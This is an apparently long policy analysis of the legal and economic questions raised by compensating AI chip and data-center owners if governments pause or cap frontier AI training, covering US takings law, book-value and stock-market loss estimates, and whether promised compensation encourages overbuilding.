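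Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders's plan would be a taking, even if it seized only half of a business. He argues that calling the seizure a tax wouldn't change this, because the plan is meant to transfer control as well as money. If it did, the government could take over someone's house and call it a tax payable in land rights. Somin adds that writers and artists whose work the companies misused should sue for damages, since a public fund would not compensate them.

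Sanders's best legal answer is probably that his bill imposes a tax. Governments can collect very large taxes without compensating anyone, and Somin concedes that the line between a tax and a taking is sometimes unclear. A tax payable in cash would be easier to defend because the owners would keep their shares and votes. But it might face another obstacle, because the Constitution requires some taxes on property to be divided among the states by population.

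Three days after Sanders announced his plan, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies as a partner. If the companies agreed freely, there would be no taking. Somin thinks stakes obtained through regulatory pressure would also be legally doubtful, but less clearly unconstitutional than Sanders's plan. He also supports restricting dangerous uses of AI instead of seizing the companies, which is closer to a cap on training.

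### Trade secrets

To enforce a slowdown, officials would need to know what companies were training and how. Musser, a law student who previously researched AI and cybersecurity, warns that forcing companies to publish these details could itself be a taking. The Court recognized trade secrets as property in the Monsanto case. AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy because copyright and patents often do not protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

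Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in December 2025 when it sued to block a California law on training data. The law requires developers to publish general information, such as where their data came from and whether it includes copyrighted material. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that these disclosures threatened any actual secret. xAI's appeal was still pending in June.

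A more detailed disclosure rule could fare worse in court. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One of the two judges in the majority thought publication destroyed the secret completely and applied the total-loss rule. The other thought the rule covered only land but found a taking under the balancing test. Judges could disagree in the same way about a ban that left AI chips with no use.

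Musser suggests ways to lower the risk. A law should not promise to keep information secret if officials may later need to release it, because in the Monsanto case the duty to pay depended on such a promise. Lawmakers could also send disputes about compensation to arbitration first. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies no way to claim payment, which helps explain why the court struck down the whole law. A slowdown may require publishing very little, if inspectors can see most of the information in confidence.

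### Foreign owners and China

Foreign companies that own data centers in the United States can bring the same constitutional claims as American ones. Some could also go to arbitration under an investment treaty, as Vattenfall did against Germany. Investors from South Korea and Singapore can do this under trade agreements with the United States, but investors from Britain and Japan cannot. Investors covered by an agreement might still find it hard to win. Modern US agreements usually provide that rules protecting public health or safety, if they treat foreign and domestic owners alike, are not expropriation except in rare circumstances. In 2005 a tribunal rejected a claim by Methanex, a Canadian company, over California's ban on a gasoline additive. An order aimed only at foreign-owned data centers would be easier to challenge, although the government might then rely on the national security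 exceptions in many of these agreements.

China's constitution also provides for compensation when the state expropriates private property. But Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws for violating the constitution, so owners are much less able to force a payment. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which also uses large halls of specialized computers, without a national program to compensate the miners. State-owned companies also run many Chinese data centers, and paying them would largely move money from one part of the state to another. Under an international agreement, the United States might therefore owe its companies large sums for seized chips, while China could choose how much to pay.

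### How much would be a legal debt?

US law probably lets Congress decide whether to pay owners for a cap or a short pause, so the owner in the example could lose 35 and be owed nothing. If the government seized chips, it would owe at least their market value, and Congress could decide only whether to pay more. Between these two cases, a longer shutdown or more government control over the hardware makes it more likely that the government would owe compensation.

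A company could not count on a quick court ruling. The gold mine owners waited almost 16 years after the closure order for a final ruling, and the Hornes' dispute lasted more than a decade. AI chips would be obsolete long before a ruling that slow. The delay would weaken the position of an owner who needs cash to repay loans, but it would also leave the government unsure what it owes. Both sides might prefer a fixed payment in return for dropping all claims, as in the German settlements.

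Owners who lack a strong legal claim may still try to get money from Congress. Supporters of the gold mine owners repeatedly introduced bills to compensate them, starting in 1945, but Congress never passed one. In 1952 it gave the owners another year to sue, and they lost in court in 1958.

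## What would a slowdown strand, and what would compensation cost?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have spent about $1.15 trillion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and 2026. On rough assumptions, about $1 trillion of that will still be on their books at the end of 2026, and idling all of it for two years would use up about $320 billion of that value. One investor's model of a two-year pause gives a far larger loss, $20 trillion, because it counts the fall in share prices across the whole US market. A rule that let owners keep using their chips could cost them much less than any of these sums.

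### A cap that leaves the chips running

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, reaches that limit in under three hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the limit. Frontier training would therefore stop, and the clusters built for it would need other uses.

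The draft treaty leaves the chips in private hands and lets owners run existing models on them. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring. The owner of a small cluster (anything above 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) might have to move it into a larger facility but could still use it remotely. An earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also left ownership unchanged. According to that version, gathering chips in declared sites would make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the treaty. The later draft replaces "destroy" with "disable".

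Owners would lose money mainly from the extra competition to run existing models. If the price of computing fell by 20%, they would lose about a fifth of their $320 billion income over two years, or $64 billion. Much of that would go to customers through lower AI prices.

Other clauses could raise the loss. Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips, or order owners to switch chips off if nobody could verify what the chips were doing. Owners who had to switch chips off would lose all income from them until verification improved. Owners would also need approval to transfer chips, with 14 days' notice, and could rarely sell them to countries outside the treaty. A lender holding chips as collateral would therefore find them harder to sell after a default.

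Chip makers might lose more than chip owners. The treaty would let its governing council limit production to replacing old chips, plus a modest expansion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects spending figures from company filings. If equipment makes up 60% of spending, the four companies bought about $1 trillion of equipment in five years, based on the paper's figures for 2022 to 2024 and the later totals. Replacing a fifth of that equipment annually would bring suppliers about $200 billion a year, less than half of what the four are spending on equipment in 2026.

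AI labs own little hardware, so book value captures almost none of what they would lose in a slowdown, which is the chance to sell better models. Schneier and Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Under a cap the newer one would not appear, so a lab would recover some of its loss by continuing to sell the model it had, though free models from rivals would still hold down the price.

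MIRI's team proposes some compensation, mostly for small owners. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring their chips into monitored sites. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. The team rates these programs as very useful for rounding up clusters of 16 to 100 chips but gives them no role for clusters of 10,000 or more, although large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips. It seems to expect the largest owners to comply because the law requires it.

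### A halt to new construction

The direct loss from a ban on new data centers falls on unfinished sites. If buildings and power equipment make up 40% of the four companies' spending, they will cost $296 billion in 2026. If each site takes a year to build and spending is even over that year, the companies will have about half a year of this spending, or roughly $150 billion, in unfinished sites at any time. Owners could recover part of this by selling the land or moving equipment elsewhere.

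The contracts for future sites look much more alarming. Meta has committed to $279 billion of future data center leases, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. In March 2026, Microsoft had $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun. OpenAI has agreed to more than $1 trillion of deals, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, as Myers West told a US Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream*.

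But most of that money would not be a loss. If the ban releases Meta from a lease, Meta pays nothing and the landlord avoids the cost of building. The landlord loses only what it has already spent and the profit it expected. If the contract still holds Meta to the lease, Meta pays for a building that cannot open and the landlord still gets paid. A government that compensated both sides for the full value of the contract would pay twice for the same loss, and would also pay large sums that neither side had lost.

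The loss can also fall on a company that neither owns nor rents the site. Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data center that two smaller firms, Hut 8 and Fluidstack, are building for Anthropic. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the financing, and Google guaranteed it. If a ban stopped the project, the banks would probably turn to Google for repayment.

Lenders have much more at stake than they did a year ago. Large technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects AI borrowing to pass $500 billion in 2026, according to Myers West. Investors also bought more than $20 billion of securities backed by data center debt in 2025. Lenders to a company that owns only a single unfinished building would probably be among the first to ask for compensation, because the company, unlike Amazon, has no other business income to repay them.

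Suppliers would lose future sales. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the four companies and Oracle will spend about $1.09 trillion in 2027, and a ban would cancel much of that. Unless the rule forbade it, owners could still put newer chips into old buildings, which would reduce the chip makers' loss but also weaken the slowdown.

One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, wanted governments to restrict the supply of computing power but leave research on algorithms mostly free, and guessed that this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Such a rule would make chips scarce, so many owners of existing chips might gain from it and need no compensation.

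### Dismantling chips and factories

The scenario's main proposal, Plan A, begins with a temporary shutdown. Companies then build more computing power under a treaty, while governments hold back research on better algorithms. Another participant asked why governments would not go further and destroy a large share of the chips, the chip factories and the machines inside them. The participant thought rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the treaty less dangerous.

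The commenter accepted that compensation would be expensive, but at first doubted that full dismantling would cause more than twice the financial loss of Plan A. Someone replied that delaying very rapid growth by a century must cost far more than delaying it by a decade. Neither side offered a calculation, but the commenter then guessed that the first market crash under Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from full dismantling, which would make dismantling two to three times as costly.

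They also disagreed about who would be hurt. The commenter expected little damage outside the AI industry, while a reply from the scenario's side described people in 2040 who had "learned to live without computers". The draft treaty gives the reply some support, noting that some of the processes used for AI chips also make smartphone chips. Destroying those production lines would also hurt phone makers and their customers.

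A rough figure for the chips is the book value of the equipment that the four companies bought in 2025 and 2026, which will be about $570 billion at the end of 2026. That excludes the factories, whose owners are mostly outside the United States. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments would have to agree on who pays these companies before anyone could work out how much.

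Destroying only the factories would cost chip makers nearly everything, but the owners of existing chips would hold the last ones available. Those chips could gain value until they wore out, which the commenter thought would take about five years.

### The price at book value

The $1 trillion figure is based on the four companies' spending of about $410 billion in 2025 and planned spending of about $740 billion in 2026. The assumptions are that 60% of this buys equipment that lasts five years and 40% buys buildings and power systems that last twenty, that owners write off an equal share of the cost each year, and that the average purchase is made in the middle of the year. At the end of 2026, equipment bought in 2025 is then a year and a half old and has 70% of its cost left to write off, while equipment bought in 2026 has 90% left.

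| Billions of dollars | Bought in 2025 | Bought in 2026 | Left at end of 2026 | Used up in two idle years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 246 | 444 | 572 | 276 |
| Buildings and power | 164 | 296 | 440 | 46 |
| Total | 410 | 740 | 1,012 | 322 |

Equipment makes up just over half of the remaining value but 86% of the cost of idling. If the closure were temporary, a buyout covering only the chips would therefore cost almost as much as one covering whole facilities. If the closure were permanent, the buildings would add $440 billion, less whatever another user would pay for them.

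The spending plans for 2026 fit the companies' announcements. In figures EMARKETER collected in mid-2026, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Meta $130 billion to $145 billion and Microsoft about $175 billion, a total of $720 billion to $745 billion. The total for 2025 is less certain. Wachter and Wachter put it at about $360 billion for the four companies, which is lower than the total used here, probably in large part because Microsoft's financial year ended in June 2025 and companies treat leases differently. Using their figure would lower the book value by about $40 billion.

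The 60% share for servers is about what Alphabet plans for 2026, with the other 40% going to data centers and networking equipment (S&P Global, 2026). But networking equipment wears out much faster than buildings. If it made up a quarter of that 40%, the total book value would hardly change, but two idle years would cost about $360 billion.

The assumed lives are round numbers rather than the companies' own schedules, and they matter more.

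| Assumed life of equipment | Book value at end of 2026 | Used up in two idle years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.93 trillion | $0.47 trillion |
| 4 years | $0.98 trillion | $0.39 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.01 trillion | $0.32 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.03 trillion | $0.28 trillion |

The choice of depreciation schedule changes the compensation for a permanent closure by about a tenth, but it can add two-thirds to the compensation for a two-year pause. In a pause, an owner would therefore have good reason to argue that its chips age quickly, though a company that has been telling its shareholders the opposite would be contradicting itself. A government could hold each owner to the schedule in the accounts it filed before anyone proposed the pause.

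Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies run ordinary cloud services. The four spent about $150 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. If they still spend that much each year on things other than AI, the AI share of the book value is about $750 billion and two idle years would cost about $240 billion. But the calculation also leaves out everything the four bought before 2025, as well as Oracle, xAI and the neoclouds. Oracle's spending, and what xAI and four neoclouds spent in 2025 alone, would add at least $100 billion. The totals also cover facilities around the world, some of which a US law would not reach.

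Book value is also a poor basis for compensation in a boom, because it records whatever the owner paid. Amazon raised its 2026 budget by $20 billion and blamed the rising cost of memory chips. If memory becomes cheap again, a payment based on cost would still reimburse Amazon for the peak prices it paid.

### The fall in share prices

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of what a pause would do to the stock market. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

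In his scenario, job losses and accidents alarm governments in late 2027. An international agency then restricts powerful data centers for two years from 2028. Spending on training falls by 90% and AI progress slows to a fifth of its usual speed, but cheaper computing increases the use of existing models. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half the speed it would otherwise have had.

McCluskey also assumes that investors in 2028 expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040 if there is no pause. They expect AI revenue to grow from $350 billion in 2025 to $200 trillion in 2040, more than six times the present US economy. He presents the growth rate as a guess about what markets will believe, not as his own forecast. He treats share prices before the pause as reasonable, so he attributes none of their fall to a bubble bursting.

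On these assumptions, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, immediately falls by 27.8%, or $20 trillion.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | $4.5 trillion (56%) | $4.0 trillion (50%) |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | $7.5 trillion (34%) | $5.2 trillion (24%) |
| AI labs | $3 trillion | $2.1 trillion (69%) | $1.9 trillion (64%) |
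| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.7 trillion (44%) | $1.4 trillion (34%) |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | $4.2 trillion (12%) | $0.2 trillion (1%) |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20.0 trillion (28%) | $12.7 trillion (18%) |

Other companies' shares recover almost completely within a year. They fall at first because investors panic and some have to sell to repay loans, but the companies lose little business. They may also benefit from cheaper borrowing, since McCluskey expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one. A government that compensated their shareholders for the first day's fall would pay $4 trillion for a mostly temporary loss.

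McCluskey tested how much the result depends on his guesses.

| Assumption | Range tested | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training runs | low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Speed of progress after the pause | 75% to 30% of normal | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Growth in available computing power | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% |
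| How many tasks AI has still to take over | few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |

The fall is 18.9% if the first two assumptions are both set low and 35.9% if both are set high. The range would be wider if he had also varied the belief in explosive growth, which is the same in every row.

The length of the pause hardly affects McCluskey's $20 trillion estimate, probably because most of the lost revenue comes after the pause. In the model, AI companies lose about $543 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2040, before discounting, and only $1.8 trillion of that falls in the two years of the pause. Nearly all the rest comes from slower progress afterward, and McCluskey does not test a case in which AI returns to full speed. Compensation based on his estimate would therefore mostly pay investors for the effects of rules that a later government might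 or might not adopt.

The model's output also includes an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion. That cannot be right, since all the AI sectors together are worth $37 trillion before the pause. The figure is 7.5 times $112 trillion, the model's estimate of the present value of forgone revenue. McCluskey seems to have multiplied that estimate by a ratio investors use to value one year of sales. The $112 trillion already includes every year to 2040, so multiplying it counts future revenue several times.

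McCluskey has money at stake. In comments under the post, he said that about a third of his wealth was in the memory maker Micron and that he also held shares in Alphabet and ASML. He was selling some of his AI stocks each week because he feared that a debate over a pause would lower their price. But he had also given money to two groups that work on AI rules and ways to verify them, and said he would probably support a pause once it became politically possible. It is hard to tell which way these interests would push his estimate, and its assumptions about growth are a much better reason to doubt it.

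### Why nobody can bound the forgone profits

German officials tried to work out what coal plants would have earned, and estimates of RWE's lost profits alone ranged from €154 million to €5.5 billion, even though the plants sold a standard product at public prices. Lost profits would probably be harder to estimate for AI companies, because their products may not exist yet and customers may not want them.

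Forecasts for the whole industry already differ widely. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI could make up 8% to 39% of the economy by 2030. Ramzanali cites estimates that AI companies need yearly revenue of $650 billion (J.P. Morgan) or $2 trillion (the consultancy Bain) to justify their investment. The companies may not earn that much, and Schneier and Sanders doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic will ever make lasting profits.

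Profits are harder to predict than revenue. A profit margin of 10% on McCluskey's $112 trillion would be $11 trillion, and a margin of 30% would be $34 trillion. But a pause might save some companies money. Forecasts from early 2026 showed OpenAI spending more cash than it took in until 2030 and Anthropic making a small profit in 2029 at the earliest. If those forecasts held, a pause in 2028 and 2029 would cost OpenAI no profit in those years, although its investors would still wait longer for the profits they hoped for.

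The companies' own claims could not determine how much compensation they were owed, because rivals cannot all succeed. If three labs each told a court that they would have captured half the market, paying every claim in full would mean the public paid for one and a half times the whole market. To reach an accurate total, someone would have to judge which lab would have failed.

Economic theory may provide a basis for estimating compensation. Wachter and Wachter conservatively assume that the last dollar a company invests just breaks even, so the earnings expected from it are worth exactly what the hardware cost. An owner who received full book value for such hardware soon after buying it would have little forgone profit left to claim. Earlier investments may have been far more profitable, and some may have been mistakes.

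A law could also limit how many years of future profit count toward compensation. The European Commission refused to count RWE's profits beyond about three years. Counting only the two years of a pause would reduce forgone revenue in McCluskey's model to $1.8 trillion. At margins of 10% to 30%, the forgone profit would be about $180 billion to $550 billion, a range that includes the $320 billion at book value. The overlap is partly luck, but it suggests that the very large estimates result from counting income expected long after the pause, rather than income lost during it.

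### How large are these sums?

Germany's payments to the owners of its coal and nuclear plants, including the auctions and the lignite reserve, come to about €9 billion, or roughly $10 billion. Idling the four companies' hardware for two years would cost about thirty times as much at book value. The US economy is about six times the size of Germany's, so the cost would be about five times as large relative to national income.

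In 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the best-known part of the bank rescue. According to Ramzanali, the wider rescue included trillions of dollars of loans, guarantees and purchases across more than 20 programs. In dollar terms, then, an AI buyout at book value would be no larger than what Congress accepted in that crisis. But the government recovered most of the money it put into the banks because it had made loans and bought shares, whereas paying owners to keep their facilities idle for two years would give it nothing to sell afterward.

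The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, which gives another way to compare the estimates.

| Loss | Amount | Share of one year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap that lowers the price of computing by 20% for two years | $0.06 trillion | 1% |
| Two idle years, at book value | $0.32 trillion | 5% |
| Permanent closure, at book value | $1.0 trillion | 14% |
| AI sectors' market value, one year into the pause | $12.5 trillion | 180% |
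| First fall in the whole S&P 500 | $20.0 trillion | 290% |

The government could borrow enough to cover any of the first three, whichever tax eventually repaid the debt. No government could insure shareholders against falls as large as the last two, and much of the money would have to come from the households whose pensions had lost it. If a slowdown caused losses on this scale, any compensation would cover only a small part of them, and lawmakers would have to choose which owners to pay.

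### Buying after a crash

MacCarthy and Klaus noted that AI shares were already falling before the US elections of November 2026, although no government had ordered a slowdown. Such a fall lowers the cost of a buyout based on market value but leaves book value unchanged until the owners write down their assets. If the resale price of chips halved, the four companies' equipment would sell for about $290 billion while still being valued at $570 billion on their books. Owners would then argue for book value, and a government that had promised it in advance would have to pay the higher price.

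After a crash, public bodies could buy data centers for Ramzanali's proposed public cloud at very low prices, sometimes in court-ordered auctions. The sellers would be neoclouds and the separate companies that own single sites, since these are the most likely to go bankrupt. National laboratories could run the data centers the government bought. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up the price of assets that nobody else wants, and thinks the public should get something in return for any relief it gives the companies, such as shares.

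Suppose a neocloud has chips with a book value of 100 and owes its lenders 80. After a crash, the chips sell for 30. If the government pays the market price of 30 instead of the book value of 100, taxpayers save 70, but the lenders lose 50 and the shareholders lose everything. The pension funds and insurers that fund such loans would bear much of the loss.

It would also reach only a small part of the industry. xAI and the four neoclouds that Wachter and Wachter examined spent about $38 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of what the four largest companies spent. Amazon and Microsoft are unlikely to sell their data centers in bankruptcy and more likely to bid for those of other companies. If they won, the crash would move chips from weak companies to strong ones that could use them for frontier training.

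Schneier and Sanders want the US government to buy AI labs rather than data centers. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would take the companies over and run their research like a national laboratory, with no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. The plan is meant to make AI serve the public, but it could also slow AI development, because it would limit training according to its public costs and benefits and give up the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Once the government owned the two labs, it could stop their training runs without compensating anyone, though it would still have to deal with Google and other rivals.

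Waiting for a crash is risky because, if none comes, a year's delay would nearly double the cost of a pause. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the four largest companies will spend about $985 billion in 2027. If they do, the book value of their purchases since 2025 will reach nearly $1.8 trillion by the end of that year, and idling everything for two years will cost about $600 billion instead of $320 billion. A crash would stop much of that spending and lower the price of what the companies already own.

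## Does the promise of payment encourage more building?

A promise to pay owners could make a buyout more expensive, because a company that expects compensation has less reason to limit its building before a slowdown. The theory is strong, but there is much less evidence of how large the effect is. A government could avoid most of the effect by paying only for hardware bought before a cut-off date, provided investors believed that it would refuse to pay for the rest.

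### Why repayment leads to overbuilding

The argument comes from research on land. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) asked when a government should pay for land it takes for public projects. They found that if an owner's buildings do not affect which land the government takes, paying nothing leads to the efficient amount of building and full compensation does not.

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extended the argument to all changes in government policy, which it treated as similar in many respects to other business risks. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) compared these changes to floods. If the state repays flood losses, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits while taxpayers cover the damage.

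Suppose a company spends K on AI hardware. There is a 20% chance that a government stops it, in which case it earns nothing. Otherwise it earns revenue of 20√K, so each extra unit of spending adds less revenue than the one before. The first 25 spent brings in 100, and the next 75 brings in another 100.

Without compensation, the company expects a profit of 0.8 × 20√K − K, or 16√K − K. One more unit of spending adds 8/√K to expected revenue and costs 1, so the company stops buying when K reaches 64, where the two are equal. If nobody else gains or loses, this amount is also efficient, meaning that it leaves society as a whole best off.

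| What the state pays after a stop | Company's expected profit | Investment chosen | State's expected payment | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16√K − K | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Lost revenue | 20√K − K | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| The sum invested | 16√K − 0.8K | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| A fixed sum of 50 | 16√K − K + 10 | 64 | 10 | 64 |

If the state repays lost revenue, the company earns the same with or without a stop, so it ignores the risk and invests 100. The extra 36 of hardware adds only 32 to expected revenue, which wastes 4.

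Repaying the sum invested costs the state half as much but causes just as much overbuilding. At an investment of 100, the last unit of hardware would earn what it cost if there were no stop. A refund of its cost is therefore worth as much to the company as the revenue that unit would have earned.

A fixed payment of any size makes the company richer without changing what it builds, because buying another chip would not increase the payment.

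In *Takings and Givings*, Shapiro (2012) considers a building project that would return 9% when the interest rate is 8%, but there is a 20% chance that the government will demolish it. With full compensation, the owner is sure of the 9% and goes ahead. Without compensation, Shapiro puts the expected return at 7.2%, which is too low to justify the project. That figure counts only the lost income. If the owner also loses the money invested, the expected return is -12.8%.

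How much a promise distorts investment depends on how likely a stop is.

| Chance of a stop | Efficient investment | Investment with full repayment | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 64 | 100 | 4 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 |

A promise of payment hardly affects how much the company builds when a stop is very unlikely, but if a stop is as likely as not, the promise leads the company to build four times as much as it should. Most investors probably think a long pause is unlikely, so a promise made now might do little harm at first. It would do much more harm once a slowdown law had a real chance of passing, which is when owners would lobby hardest for such a promise.

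The example exaggerates the effect of a cap on training, because owners could still use their chips to run existing models. If the company kept 40% of its revenue after a stop, the efficient investment would be 77 instead of 64, and full repayment would cause less overbuilding.

### When the investment endangers others

A government would presumably stop frontier training because it was dangerous. If so, an investment of 64 is already too much. Suppose each unit of investment causes an expected harm of 0.6 to other people. Each unit then costs society 1.6 rather than 1, and the efficient investment falls to 25.

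| Investment | Expected revenue less cost | Expected harm to others | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 64 | 64 | 38.4 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The promise of full repayment now wipes out the whole benefit of the investment. But refusing to pay would not be enough to bring the company down to 25, because the company would still ignore the harm to others. The government would also need a tax of 0.6 per unit, a limit on size, or a rule making the company liable for the harm.

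In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1989) thinks it can even be efficient to charge companies for past harm when new evidence shows that an activity was dangerous all along. He points out that companies sometimes know about such dangers before the government does. An AI lab would have more reason to investigate its own models if it expected to pay for harm discovered later than if it expected compensation when the models were banned.

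### What companies do if they expect nothing

Refusing to pay also has risks. Blume and colleagues made an exception for a government that considers only the costs in its own budget. A ban without compensation costs the treasury little, so such a government may regulate too readily, and having to pay could improve its decisions.

But officials can ignore benefits as well as costs. Shapiro notes that governments sometimes fail to adopt good policies because they cannot afford them. That could easily happen with AI, because much of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to foreigners and future generations, who pay no taxes to the government that acts. If that government had to cover the owners' whole loss, it might do too little.

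Kaplow also separates the value of a policy from the value of what it destroys. If the government demolishes a building for a road that nobody needed, the building is still gone, and it would have been better never to have put it up. Chips that stand idle through an unnecessary pause are likewise wasted. So even people who think a pause would be a mistake have some reason to want companies to consider the risk of one.

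Fear of a ban without compensation might also make companies hurry. Suppose a training run is worth 100 to a lab, which can finish it in a year for 60 or in six months for 80. There is a 30% chance of a ban in the second half of the year, which would stop the slower run. If the state pays nothing, the slower run has an expected profit of 10 and the faster one a profit of 20, so the lab rushes. If the state would cover the lost 100, the slower run has a profit of 40 and the lab can take its time. This is a good argument for some payment, because a lab in a hurry may cut back on safety testing.

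Companies might also build more to make themselves harder to stop. Kaplow discusses a version of this argument in which owners develop their land heavily so that the government will take someone else's. He doubts that this matters much, because an owner who overbuilds loses more if the government takes the land anyway, and because most regulations cover whole classes of activity rather than one owner.

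His reply is less convincing for AI, where a few companies own much of the compute and the stock market depends heavily on them. In the example, a company that receives no compensation expects a profit of 64 if it invests 64. If investing 100 cut the chance of a stop from 20% to 10%, it would expect a profit of 80. The larger investment would be more profitable if it cut the chance to anything below 18%. Blume and colleagues similarly concluded that, for land, neither full payment nor no payment is generally efficient when owners can influence the government's decision by what they build.

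Owners who won't be compensated also have more reason to lobby against a stop. A company that has invested 64 would lose 160 in revenue from a stop, so it would spend up to 16 to cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%. With full repayment, it would gain nothing from lobbying. But Kaplow warns that if governments make a habit of buying off opponents, more people will seek privileges that the government may later have to buy back.

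Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the basic result. In his model, landowners authorize how much land the government acquires, and they invest efficiently under any compensation rule. His finding probably does not carry over to AI, because a few companies would receive most of the compensation while taxpayers in general would pay for it.

### Evidence from boats and coal plants

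Governments often pay fishers to scrap their boats when there are too many boats for the number of fish. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, note that these buybacks have a better reputation than other fishing subsidies, most of which probably harm fish stocks, but show how a buyback can backfire when boat owners expect it.

Nobody would build a fishing boat that costs 100 and will earn 90 over its life. But if the owner expects the government to buy it for 60 halfway through its life, the boat will bring in 45 from fishing and 60 from the government, a total of 105. The expected buyback makes it profitable to build a boat that the government then has to pay to remove.

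Some owners expecting a buyback have also kept fishing permits they were not using. If a program favors the most active fishers, others have a reason to catch more to qualify, while those who have already cut back to protect the fish may get nothing. In Norway, boat owners were planning to fund a buyback themselves but gave up when they learned that the government was prepared to pay. Similarly, owners expecting an AI buyout might keep obsolete chips plugged in so that they count as working capacity, and a lab that had already slowed down voluntarily could receive less than its rivals.

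Some economists hoped that tradable catch quotas would solve the problem, since an owner with a guaranteed share of the catch has less reason to race for fish. Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that quotas cannot be relied on to remove the problem completely. This suggests that tradable limits on compute might not stop companies from building in the hope of a buyout either.

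The fishing research is better evidence of how the incentive works than of how many extra boats were built. Fishers may also have learned to expect buybacks because governments repeated them, whereas no government has yet bought out AI compute.

Sen and Schickfus found that investors in German power companies expected the state to pay for stranded coal plants before it had promised to. But they inferred this from share prices, which can't show whether any company built a plant, or kept one open, because it expected payment. RWE's newest coal units opened in 2012, years before the compensation deal, and the company had ordinary commercial reasons to build them.

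### Exempting existing facilities

A government can also protect owners by applying a new rule only to new facilities. Shavell (2008) argues that this is sometimes desirable, because people who have already spent money to comply with the old rule would have to spend more to comply with the new one. The benefit of making them change may not be worth that extra cost.

Kaplow had already pointed out that an exemption encourages early investment just as a payment does, and sometimes more. If a ban applied only to new data centers, existing ones would face less competition. If there were a 20% chance of a ban, and the ban would raise an existing facility's revenue by half, the company in the example would invest 121, compared with 100 if the state promised to repay all its losses.

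An exemption also lets the dangerous activity continue. Kaplow therefore ranks payment above exemption when both give owners the same protection, and exemption above a delay that lets newcomers escape the rule as well. Exempting existing clusters from a training cap would be an especially poor choice, because those are the clusters the cap is meant to restrain.

Kaplow argues that governments should treat gains and losses from a rule alike, so a state that compensates owners for chips that lose value might also tax the increase in value of chips that become scarce. The tax could help pay for the buyout, but owners would invest less if they expected it. Politicians hear many more requests for compensation than for taxes on windfalls.

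### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

In early November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a government guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the "loan to value", meaning how much a company can borrow against an asset (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*). When an interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she also linked the idea to uncertainty about how long AI data centers would last.

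A higher loan-to-value ratio would allow much more building. If lenders cover 60% of the cost of a facility, a company with $40 billion of its own money can build $100 billion worth. If a guarantee leads them to cover 80%, the same $40 billion pays for $200 billion. Economists worry about this effect, which Friar presented as a benefit.

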